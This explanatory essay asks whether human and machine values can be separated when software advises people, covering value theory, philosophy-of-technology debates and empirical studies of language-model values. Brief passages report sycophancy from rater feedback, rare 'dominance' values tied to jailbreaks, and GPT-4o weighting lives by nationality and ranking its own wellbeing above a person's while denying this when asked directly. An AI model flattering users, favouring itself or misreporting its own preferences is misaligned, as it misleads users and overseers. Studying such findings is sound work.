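# Human values and machine values when software takes part in decisions

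## What values are and what it would mean to separate them

Software that ranks, scores, advises and drafts now takes part in many human decisions. Rankings and most advice put some things above others, which is why philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists speak of a machine's values as well as its users' values. When a person decides with the help of software, it is not obvious in what sense anyone can still tell the person's values from the machine's.

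Suppose a woman's employer offers her a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She asks a large language model (an AI program trained on a great deal of text, which writes replies to what a user types) what she should weigh. The reply covers salary, seniority, the cost of moving, her partner's attachment to the city and the strain that either choice could put on the relationship, but it doesn't recommend a choice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a version of this case in an experiment on whether such conversations change what people prioritise, and it points out that a reply can look balanced and still give one side more room. If this reply spends four sentences on her career and one on her partner, and advancement matters more to her by the end of the evening than it did at the start, she may have found out what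 she cared about all along, or she may have taken on the reply's emphasis.

Conversations like hers are common enough that developers plan for them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists life advice among the deeply personal matters that people bring to its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI says that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and go through the pros and cons rather than give an answer. Advisers that raise considerations and leave the choice open are therefore designed for commercial products as well as for laboratory studies.

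### Values, preferences, attitudes and priorities

Here, a value is a general standard that a person uses across many situations to rank states of affairs as better or worse. This is close to how the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the field, uses the word. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals, apply beyond any one situation and serve as standards for judging actions and people. Each person ranks their values by importance, and what they do depends on the trade-off among the values relevant to the case. People seldom notice this, and by Schwartz's account they become aware of their values when an action has conflicting implications for different things they cherish. The job offer is such a case. The woman consults the model because she now has to find out whether she cares more about advancement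 or her partner's happiness, which she does not need to know on most days.

Unlike goals, values are never completed. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, draws on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's point that fairness guides what a person does but is not something the person tries to reach. Getting a job, by contrast, is a goal that a person can complete.

An attitude is directed at a particular thing. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. The woman may dislike the other city, for example, and one good weekend there can change that attitude without changing her values.

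The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Here the word means a ranking of particular options, which may or may not express a value. The woman may prefer the new job because she values achievement, because she wants financial security, or because she cannot stand her present manager, and her choice looks the same in each case. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him. His definition would not suit the present subject, because a theory that records only what she chose cannot address whose value lay behind the choice.

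She may also have no preference yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that more knowledge or reflection would resolve in exactly one way from gaps with several possible resolutions and gaps with none. If her reflection could lead to only one preference, a good conversation helps her find what she already preferred. If it could lead to several, the order and emphasis of the model's points may determine which one she forms, and nothing she believed or valued beforehand would make that preference a mistake.

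A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to others in a particular judgment. Schwartz uses "value priorities" for the lasting order that characterises a person, while Rahman and colleagues use the term for the values active in one judgment and call the lasting order a hierarchy. This report uses the narrower sense because priorities and hierarchies can change separately. A hierarchy usually changes over years, but priorities respond to context, so an evening's conversation could alter the weights behind one decision without changing the hierarchy.

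### What people value and what is valuable

What people value can differ from what is valuable. People value things that are not valuable, sometimes while knowing that they shouldn't, and they overlook things that are. This is a problem for some philosophers' attempts to define the valuable as whatever people value. A common response is to explain value in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an attitude or an action whether or not anyone heeds them. On this account, something is of value if there are normative reasons to value it. A beautiful painting gives people reason to admire it even while it sits unseen in an attic. Likewise, the woman may give most weight to the job title but have better reason to give most weight to her partner.

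Some people deny that value can exist independently of valuing in this way. Steinert traces the dispute to two nineteenth-century German thinkers: Hermann Lotze, who held that values do not depend on anyone's subjective attitudes, and Wilhelm Windelband, who held that without will and feeling there would be no value. The disagreement affects what one can say about influence. Someone who accepts the reasons account can say that a conversation changed the woman's values for the better or for the worse, whereas a psychologist's questionnaire can show only that they changed. But one can ask whose value something is without settling this dispute, because the question applies as much to bad values as to good ones, and a miser's greed may be entirely his own.

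### Schwartz's circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements he takes to be universal: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate their interactions, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranges the values in a circle by how easily they can be pursued together. Achievement is next to power because personal success tends to raise a person's standing, which helps her succeed further. It is opposite benevolence because pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping people who need help. The circle reduces to two opposed pairs of broader groups: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

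| Higher-order group | Basic values | A consideration from the job case |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | A new city and more say over her work |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, partly hedonism | Higher pay and a senior title |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | The settled life she would leave |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Her partner's welfare |

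The first two rows mainly concern a person's own interests, and the last two mainly concern her relations with others. Rahman and colleagues call these personal focus and social focus. The two conflict in the job offer.

The theory concerns how important a person's values are relative to one another. Someone who rates every value at 5 on a six-point scale and someone who rates every value at 3 have the same priorities, so researchers subtract each person's average rating before they compare people. After that subtraction, if one value rises, at least one other must fall. The theory predicts which values will fall, and experiments that Hanel and colleagues review support the prediction: when researchers raised one type of value, neighbouring types on the theory's circle rose with it, types at right angles did not change, and opposite types fell. Researchers have also replicated the circular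 structure in over 80 countries.

The number of values is less settled. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divide the same circle into 19 values and compare it to the continuum of colours, where any set of boundaries is partly arbitrary. A claim that an AI model moved someone towards self-enhancement is therefore easier to defend than a claim that it moved her towards one narrow value but not the neighbouring one.

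The ten values are also abstract, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to infer values from decisions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that they usually cannot be tied directly to behaviour. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory out of concern for the community, because it brings jobs, and another opposes it out of the same concern. The job case is similar. In the version that Rahman and colleagues gave to participants, the partner likes the city but dislikes his own job, so concern for him could be a reason to move or to stay. People also interpret the same value word differently. When researchers in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom asked for situations in which equality mattered, some people thought of treating children alike, others of equal pay and others of racism. Similarly, "family" may refer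 to quite different things when a woman and an AI model both rank it first.

### What "machine value" can refer to

A machine value is a priority that someone attributes to software. Using the phrase doesn't require assuming that the machine cares about anything, and a follower of Windelband could use it as shorthand. However, people apply it to several different things.

It may refer to the designer's aim. In the woman's case, the developer may want her to make the decision herself, and may instruct the model not to recommend anything.

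It may also refer to the system's training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the system to increase. For example, if the developer trained the system to write replies that human raters scored highly, and raters preferred replies that encouraged what the user was already leaning towards, then training rewarded encouragement, whatever the developer intended.

Other writers use "values" to mean a pattern in outputs. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of the company's AI model Claude, counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. In one example, a user complains that a job does not match the role. A reply that suggests reshaping the role prioritizes personal agency, and one that suggests using the job to build new skills prioritizes professional growth. In the woman's conversation,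 the pattern would be the four sentences on career against one on the partner, particularly if replies to thousands of other people were similarly lopsided.

Finally, the phrase may mean a disposition of the model, which is a standing tendency to produce that emphasis, including in future conversations. Patterns are fallible evidence of dispositions, since the four sentences may be there because she mentioned her career four times. Huang and colleagues are careful to make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. A disposition also does not have to be a stored rule. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish systems in which engineers write values down explicitly, for instance as a formula that gives income a certain weight, from systems that pick up priorities implicitly from patterns in data.

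These can conflict in a single conversation. The developer aims at neutrality, the training rewards encouragement, the reply focuses on salary, and a slightly different question would have changed that emphasis. Philosophers of technology draw a related distinction between the values designers intend, the values a design embodies and the values that arise in use. Anyone who says that the woman's values have merged with the machine's should be able to say which of the machine's values they mean.

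### Ways of being separable

"Separable" is no clearer than "machine value", and claims that use it are easy to confuse. This section therefore proposes the following working distinction between four senses of the word.

A machine's value and a user's value are separable in meaning if we can describe each without mentioning the other. "Gives more space to income than to relationships" is separable from the woman's values because it describes only the machine's replies. "Helps the user act on her own values" is not, because nobody can say what it requires in her case without saying what she values.

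Human and machine values are separable in origin if one can trace a value to the person or to the machine. If a person never mentioned seniority but gives it great weight after the model raises it, the model seems to be the source, though she may have wanted seniority for years and needed only the reminder.

Separability by intervention depends on whether changing one side's values changes the other's. Suppose the developer rewrites the model's instructions so that replies dwell on the relationship. If her values stay the same, the machine's value is separable from hers in that direction. The other direction has to be tested separately, and the result may depend on the time span. A change in one woman's values will not alter the model immediately, but if a developer keeps retraining the model on its users' choices, many such changes may alter it over a year.

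Last, values are separable from data if observations are enough to show which value belongs to which party. A transcript may not be enough. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrored its users, answering "authenticity" with "authenticity", and when both parties voice the same value, the transcript does not show who holds it independently. The results also depend on how values are counted. In 308,210 subjective conversations, the researchers inferred Claude's values from how it framed its replies but, to protect privacy, credited users only with values they had stated outright. They found no AI value in 1.4 percent of the conversations and no human value in 54.9 percent. They attribute this asymmetry to their method, so it does not show that users brought fewer values to the conversations.

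Values can be separable in one sense but not in another, and this is not specific to computers. If parents raise a daughter to be honest, her honesty comes at least largely from them. (Tzeng and Dignum write that values are not innate, while Hanel and colleagues cite evidence of a significant genetic component, so she may have both inherited it and learned it from them.) We can describe her honesty without mentioning her parents, so it is separable from them in meaning. When she is six, a change in what her parents praise would probably change her too. By thirty, she may stay honest even if they start committing fraud. A guest who sees the family only at dinner could not tell whether she values honesty or is acting honest for her mother's sake.

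Most people would still call the daughter's honesty her own, certainly at thirty, so it can be hers even though she got it from someone else. People who agree on this disagree about what makes it hers, and the same disagreement applies to the woman who closes her laptop with a new sense of how much the job matters.

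## How a tool can embody a value

Many people would say that the woman with the job offer has values, but the language model she consults is a tool and has none, so any values in the conversation come from her or from the company that made the model. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad, and only people's uses of it are. If the thesis is right, there are no machine values to distinguish from hers.

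Most philosophers of technology now reject the neutrality thesis, although engineers and the general public often take it for granted. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended it most fully. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he grants that artefacts (objects that people make to perform functions) can have normative significance, but he thinks they get it from how people choose to view and use them, and he recommends paying attention to the people who make the decisions. He gave a full argument for neutrality in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014).

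### The argument for neutrality

Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. An artefact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if someone can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values at all or embody them only in a trivial sense.

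Pitt doesn't explicitly defend the first premise, but Miller finds two likely reasons for it. Pitt is a pragmatist, and pragmatists hold that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it affects people's lives. He also defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, and it is hard to see how a value could motivate someone who cannot recognise it.

For the second premise, Pitt imagines a drawing of a road bridge and asks where on it we can see the value. Someone might point to the height of the bridge above the road, but the drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks out one of them as a human value. We cannot see a value in the finished bridge either, because it consists of bricks and stones, and a value has no colour or weight. Pitt adds that one object can mean different things to different people. The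 president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would embody, if it embodies any.

Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by an established method or by a cheaper new one. How much evidence of safety they require depends on how they weigh safety against cost, so the ceiling reflects their values. Pitt accepts this, but he thinks it is true of all human decisions. In his view, calling technology value-laden in this sense is "trivial" because it means only that people made decisions about it.

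### Miller's objections

Miller objects to the first premise because a value can be present even if no one can detect it. He also rejects the definition of values that the premise relies on, because a person can value the beauty of mathematics without any motivation to do mathematics. Some embedded values are effective because people overlook them. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but most people who sit there probably never ask what the bars are for.

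Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects neutrality but thinks these objections fail. Somebody may still be able to identify a value that most people overlook. For example, a programmer could tell from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need an artefact with a value that nobody can identify, and he doesn't give one. Heyndels seems right, so the argument depends on the second premise.

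Miller disputes that premise, pointing out that designers sometimes write down their values. The design documents for one computer game, which teaches girls to program, list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Where there are no documents, one can ask what reason there is for a feature. Answering takes reasoning as well as looking, as scientific observation does. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be a report that water drops behave oddly near charged plates. The stadium's physical features also limit what people can plausibly take it to mean, since a dozen dingy benches would not have looked like a bid for prestige.

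Miller then proposes that an artefact may be said to embody a value if it has a function laden with that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. The bars on the bench are a good example if nobody can give another reason for them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value. Miller's own example of an artefact that fails the condition is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He takes the fault to reveal tacit judgments by the camera's makers about whose needs mattered, even if nobody intended it.

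Heyndels thinks a defender of neutrality could answer that design documents and messages are separate from the physical object. In his view, the mistake is to look for values in a list of physical properties. Such a list also leaves out functions, and without functions nobody can say that a hammer is a bad hammer. Yet biologists identify the functions of organs, and historians establish what designers intended. If researchers can show that someone put the bars on the bench to keep homeless people off it, and that the bars mostly do so, they have identified the bars' function empirically. Getting from that function to a value still requires a moral judgment, and Miller accepts that the theories involved are normative. Pitt could refuse to call the result empirical for that reason, but that would not show that the bench embodies no value.

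Miller answers the remaining charge, triviality, by arguing that values in artefacts last longer than the decisions that put them there. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used 8-inch floppy disks still controlled the United States' nuclear arsenal. Pitt might say that only the effects of a decision have lasted, not a value. But when the people who decided are dead and their successors disagree with them, the values of living people no longer explain why the subway excludes anyone, and an explanation has to include how it was built. This reply is weaker for software that a company can rewrite quickly.

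Each side also accuses the other of helping people avoid blame. Pitt worries that someone who shoots a person will blame the gun, and Miller replies that arms dealers say they only sell neutral tools. Neither complaint settles where values are, since a gun could embody a value without reducing the guilt of the person who fires it.

### Designing for a value

Miller's condition covers only some cases. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, offer a more general account, which I will call the design account. An artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and using it is conducive to that value because of that design.

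The main example is a sea dike, which embodies safety because engineers design it to protect people from floods and it does. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because its designers meant it to improve patients' well-being and it doesn't. The benefit must also come from what the designers did to achieve it. Suppose engineers build a sea wall for safety and it crumbles, but a heavy terrace they added for its looks keeps the water out. The structure was meant for safety and makes people safer, but it does not embody safety, because nothing its designers did for safety produced that effect.

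Kroes and van de Poel contrast a dike with a kitchen knife. Tollon (2021) explains in *Artifacts and affordances* that the dike's function, preventing flooding, can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A knife's function is to cut. Cutting may contribute to someone's health, but health is not part of the knife's function, so an ordinary knife does not embody it.

The design account distinguishes precisely between intended values, embodied values and the values realised in use. An artefact's embodied value is the one it serves, when used properly, because people designed it to. Neither intended nor realised values are a good guide to the artefact itself. Designers with good intentions can still build something useless, and one crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since its owner may have misused it or the circumstances may have been exceptional.

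Van de Poel has since applied this distinction to AI systems, whose design continues after release because people may need to respond in different ways when the realised value differs from the intended one. Suppose a developer wants its model to leave decisions to users. If the model does this in normal use, but some users treat the first option it mentions as a recommendation, the developer can try to change how people use it. If the model's ordinary replies push people towards one option, the embodied value already differs from the intended one, and the developer has to change the design. If the model works as planned but people stop talking to their partners about big decisions, which nobody foresaw, the developer may have to add a new value to its aims.

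### Klenk's objections and the best reply

The philosopher Michael Klenk has two main objections to the design account, and Tollon endorses both. One is that the account makes embodied values hard to know. Nobody can see a designer's intentions, and the object is weak evidence of them. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Surviving documents help, but they don't solve the whole problem. If one engineer designs a device for one purpose and another copies it exactly for a different purpose, the two identical devices may embody different values. It is also unclear whose intentions count when a large team designs something.

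The other objection is that, on the design account, an artefact seems unable to gain a new value, because its history is fixed once somebody has made it. It can lose the value it was designed for if it stops contributing to that value. Yet people often adapt technology to purposes its designers never considered. Klenk mentions portable cassette players that people used to listen to religious sermons.

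The best reply open to van de Poel is that an artefact consists of a physical structure and a use plan, which is an account of how to use the structure to achieve some goal. Someone who listens to one sermon on a cassette player has only used it in an unusual way. But if users work out a new way of using the players and teach it to others, they have designed a new use plan, and the artefact can embody a new value although its structure has not changed. Van de Poel can also accept that identical objects may embody different values, because they may come with different use plans.

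Heyndels has a similar reply. He distinguishes the function that the original designer intended from the functions that later users intend. If most later uses deserve a different moral judgment from the original purpose, the embodied value can change. Historians often find out what people intended, even though it is difficult.

These replies explain how an artefact's values can change better than they explain how we can know what those values are. They also have a drawback. If users can give an artefact new values by spreading new ways of using it, we can't learn which values it embodies from its designers alone. We also have to ask what people do with it, which is where Klenk begins.

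### Affordances

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or more likely for a given user in given circumstances. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who pointed out that whether something is a seat depends partly on the sitter, since a surface at an adult's knee height is higher than a child's knee. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some group of people an ability, under certain conditions, and there is reason to respond to that ability positively (for a positive value) or negatively (for a negative one). An assault rifle gives people the ability to kill easily, and there is reason to oppose that ability, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its designer intended.

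An affordance exists whether or not anyone acts on it, so this account is not a restatement of the neutrality thesis. In Tollon's example, a glass of water affords drinking even to someone who isn't thirsty. Klenk likewise thinks that a rifle on an uninhabited planet would still afford shooting, though it would plausibly lose its value there, since nobody judges rifles by how they would perform in such a place.

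Klenk's account risks implying that artefacts embody far too many values. In a short comedy film, a man murders his victim with a spoon over many years, so even a spoon affords killing. Klenk therefore considers how many people gain an ability from the artefact, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. By these measures, a spoon barely affords killing. But he admits that nobody can define "normal" without relying on practical interests, so people who disagree about which uses are normal will disagree about which values an artefact embodies.

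Tollon extends the account by grading affordances. Some are more meaningful to a person than others, because of her history and concerns. A path through a forest may be a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Affordances also differ in force, since a design can merely permit an action or press people towards it. This matters for software, because almost any feed lets a user stop reading, but some make stopping much harder than others. (Mediation theorists go further and hold that a technology helps to shape both its user and the world she acts in.)

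### Four cases

The accounts agree about the dike but little else. The table relies on Winner's history of the bridges being accurate.

| Case | Miller's condition | Design account | Affordance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Embodies safety | Embodies safety | Embodies safety for people living behind it |
| Bread knife | No verdict | Does not embody killing or health | Mostly positive, with some negative value |
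| Long Island bridges | Embody racism | Embody racism | Negative value while people depend on buses |
| Feed ranked by predicted clicks | Probably no verdict | Does not embody harms that nobody intended | Depends on the users and what the feed helps them do |

One strength of the design account is that it doesn't call a bread knife murderous. The knife can kill, but nobody designed it for that. An account that ignored intentions completely would need another way to avoid calling every sharp object murderous. Miller's condition doesn't apply to the knife, because the need to cut bread justifies the sharp edge. Klenk has to weigh the knife's affordances. In a kitchen, many people can use it to prepare food and few want to stab anyone, but the balance might be different in a prison.

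The most famous example in this debate comes from Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built very low bridges over the Long Island parkways. Buses could not pass under them, which kept African Americans who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges disputed that evidence in 1999, and Woolgar and Cooper also challenged the story. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that it is true. Heyndels points out that an invented case would do, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the neutralists' claim that artefacts cannot embody values.

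The history does matter for deciding what these particular bridges embody. If Moses built them low to keep buses out, they meet Miller's condition and both conditions of the design account. If he built them low to save money, their height has another reasonable justification, so Miller's condition yields no verdict. On the design account, the bridges would then not embody racism, however many bus passengers they keep from the beach. On the affordance account, the bridges' value depends on who relies on buses and how tall the buses are, not on Moses's motives. (Klenk's definition concerns abilities that an artefact gives people, and these bridges mainly take one away, so applying it means saying something like "they enable the authorities to keep bus passengers out".) If manufacturers responded by selling lower buses, as Pitt imagines they might, the bridges would lose much of their negative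 value on this account, even though nobody had altered them.

The last case is closest to the software that people use to make choices. Suppose a company's program ranks posts by how likely a user is to click on them. The company wants to show people what interests them, but angry and misleading posts get many clicks. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system (software that selects items for each user). Its designers built it to serve customers, but it systematically traps them in filter bubbles. He thinks the system fails to embody certain positive values, but does not embody disrespect or untruth, because nobody designed it for them. Once such harm is systematic, he says, the designers are obliged to redesign the system.

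That may seem too lenient toward a company that has known about the harm for years. Heyndels would go further in some cases. He thinks an artefact that contributes to social inequality can go against fairness even if its makers meant no harm. Miller's condition is unlikely to help here, because the company can reasonably justify counting clicks as an easily collected sign of interest. A component that detected when users were about to leave and showed them something infuriating would be harder to justify in that way.

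On the affordance account, the feed's value depends on what it enables people to do. The same ranking rule may help a hobbyist find others who share her interests and help someone who sells false cures find frightened patients. This account seems to describe feeds more accurately than a single verdict would, but it means that we have to specify for whom and in what circumstances when we talk about "the feed's value".

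### Which kinds of separation survive

These disagreements affect how far one can separate a machine's values from its users' values. The design account keeps them separable in meaning in ordinary cases, because one can say what a dike or a feed is for without mentioning what any particular user values. Miller's condition does too, since it concerns functions and features. The affordance account requires mentioning users' abilities and circumstances, but not their values. If one adds Tollon's meaningful affordances, which depend on a person's concerns and commitments, one can no longer fully describe what the artefact offers her without saying what she cares about.

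On the design account, one can separate values by their origin, because an embodied value is by definition one that somebody designed the artefact to serve. Users may count as designers if they spread a new use plan, but one can still ask who did the designing. Miller's condition usually leads back to the makers as well, because looking for another justification means looking for the reason they included a feature. For Klenk, the object's physical properties and its context are both necessary and neither has priority, so there may be no answer to whether the value of the feed comes from the ranking rule or from the people who use it.

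Similarly, an intervention that changes people's values may leave an artefact's value unchanged. If Winner was right, the bridges went on excluding people after many Americans had turned against segregation. The design account allows an artefact's value to persist in this way unless users establish a new use plan. On the affordance account, a change in users' abilities or circumstances can change the artefact's value even if the artefact stays the same. But a woman who stops caring about her career does not thereby change what a career-advice program enables her to do. Whether changing the program would change her values is an empirical question on any of these accounts.

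The affordance account is easier to apply to data than its rivals. Researchers can observe what people are able to do with a feed, although they need ethics to judge whether those abilities are good. The design account requires evidence of intentions, which companies may not publish, and Miller's condition requires ruling out every other reasonable justification. The affordance account therefore makes the machine's value easier to find, but on balance it separates that value less from the people who use the machine than the other accounts do.

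The design account also assumes that somebody designed the system for the value in question. Van de Poel recognises that this is a problem for software that adapts, which can stop serving a value its designers built in. A system that picks up its values from its surroundings embodies none at the start. A language model acquires many of its priorities in training, and quite possibly nobody at the company decided that it should give salary four sentences and the woman's partner one.

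## Values learned by language models

Engineers write the program that trains a language model and choose its training data. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. The priorities in the model's replies result from this process, and people mostly discover them by testing the finished model.

### Text, ratings and written principles

A language model first learns to predict how text continues by processing billions of human texts. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a model already picks up values at this stage, because authors usually write things their readers will find morally acceptable. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". The model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one of the likelier ones. People write "morally wrong" after such words far more often than "OK", so the model does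 too, although nobody gave it a rule about killing.

Heylighen assumes here that the people who wrote the training text follow conventional norms. Many do, but people also write propaganda and speeches for villains, and a prompt that begins like one of those makes an uglier continuation more likely. Writers also disagree with each other. Some would tell the woman to take the job because an offer like this comes once, and others would tell her that no job is worth losing a relationship. It seems more accurate to say that a model learns which values people express in which contexts.

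In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they liked more probable. Heylighen notes that ratings alone would teach language and general knowledge far too slowly, so they mostly adjust a model that has already learned both. He also thinks that selecting models for pleasing users makes them sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people and agree with them too readily.

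Developers also write down the values they want a model to have, as Anthropic did in its 2026 constitution for Claude. Heylighen describes such a constitution as a set of ethical rules that the model should take into account, and he expects models to become more reliable as such methods improve. In the design account's terms, a constitution states intended values, and some of them become embodied values if training for them works.

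A few principles, however, do not settle most questions about how to weigh one value against another. Anthropic trained earlier Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues could sort many of the values they found in Claude's replies under those headings, such as accessibility under helpfulness, elderly welfare under harmlessness and historical accuracy under honesty. None of the headings determines how much an old man's safety should count against his wish to live alone. The researchers also found values that Anthropic did not want, such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about 0.01 percent of conversations. Finding these values helped them identify possible jailbreaks (cases where a user gets around a model's safeguards), which they reported to the company's safety teams.

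### Measuring priorities with forced choices

One way to find priorities that nobody wrote down is to make the model choose. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and put the events in both orders because some models favour one letter when the choice is close. For each pair, this gave the probability that the model picks one event over the other.

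They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that treats the utility of each event as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The mean represents how highly the language model ranks the event, and the variance represents how much that ranking wobbles. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the function that converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose x is "a user's partner is happier", with a mean of 2, and y is "a user gets a senior title", with a mean of 1, and both variances are 1. The gap is 1, the square root of 1 + 1 is about 1.41, and 1 divided by 1.41 is about 0.71. Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick the partner's happiness roughly 76 times in 100. If both variances were 4, the same gap would give only 0.64. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation would change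 none of these predictions, so a utility of 2 means nothing by itself.

The formula fits well only if the choices are consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. If a model chose at random between every pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting, more accurately for larger models. Simple statistical tools could recover much of the ranking from the activity inside those models, which suggests that the ranking is more than a pattern in the final answers.

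Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings guide the models' behavior. They asked open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings guide behavior, though naming a painting is closer to answering a survey than to acting.

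As models from different companies became more capable, their rankings became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, but did not test this. If they are right, a woman who asks a second chatbot about her job offer gets a less independent second opinion than she may think.

"Utility Engineering" estimated how many of one thing a model would trade for another. For each kind of thing, the paper fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, on which every doubling of the number N adds the same amount of utility, and then calculated which quantities of different things had equal utility. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

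The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and subject. But a good fit shows only that one forced choice predicts another. The paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap", and such a gap would matter more than the rankings to people who take advice from these models.

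### What happens when the format changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the values that language models express in surveys depend on how the questions are presented. They gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied only the presentation. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the models replied with either a number or the words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model's values resemble one country's or another's, depending on how the evaluator listed the options.

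In a less direct test, they had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models to rate which versions they favoured. The ratings varied with whether the models had to give reasons first, the number of points on the scale (four, five or six), and the role the prompt gave the model (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach). However, for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy, three of the four kinds of change they tried made no statistically significant difference.

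These results are a strong reason not to rank models alongside countries. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models have priorities at all, because people's answers also shift with the format of a survey. Khan and colleagues chose several of their changes because researchers already knew that similar ones affect people. To tell whether models are less steady than people, one would need to compare the shifts in models' answers with how much the same format changes shift one person's answers, rather than with differences between countries.

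Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side and once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The forced scale produced a hierarchy of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the midpoint was available, the model chose "No preference" in every comparison.

It is tempting to conclude that the forced format invented the preference. However, Mazeika and colleagues have a plausible account of what indifference looks like in a forced choice: the model keeps picking the same letter, and averaging over both orders turns this into an even split. Their fitted utilities predicted choices better after such averaging. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair of countries in both directions, and the hierarchy remained. So GPT-4o seems to have had a consistent way of breaking ties,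 which disappeared when it was free to call them ties. (This doesn't vindicate the figure of ten lives for one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate rates of exchange, so they did not test that figure directly.)

The more informative format depends on what the software will do. A chatbot can tell a user that two options are equally good, so the five-point scale better matches its situation. A program that must rank job applicants cannot leave them all tied, so a small preference could decide who gets an interview.

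Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, renamed the options or put pages of software code before them. The forced-choice ranking therefore holds up fairly well under rewording, but not when the model is allowed not to choose. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested coherence more strictly. It used 100 "ladders" of statements that vary step by step and compared each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If the steps were growing sums of money, for example, a coherent chooser that took $100 over a kayak should also take $1,000 over it. The paper concludes that its results call into question whether models' emergent values are coherent. A model may thus show few cycles among 500 assorted events and still choose inconsistently when the options differ only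 in degree.

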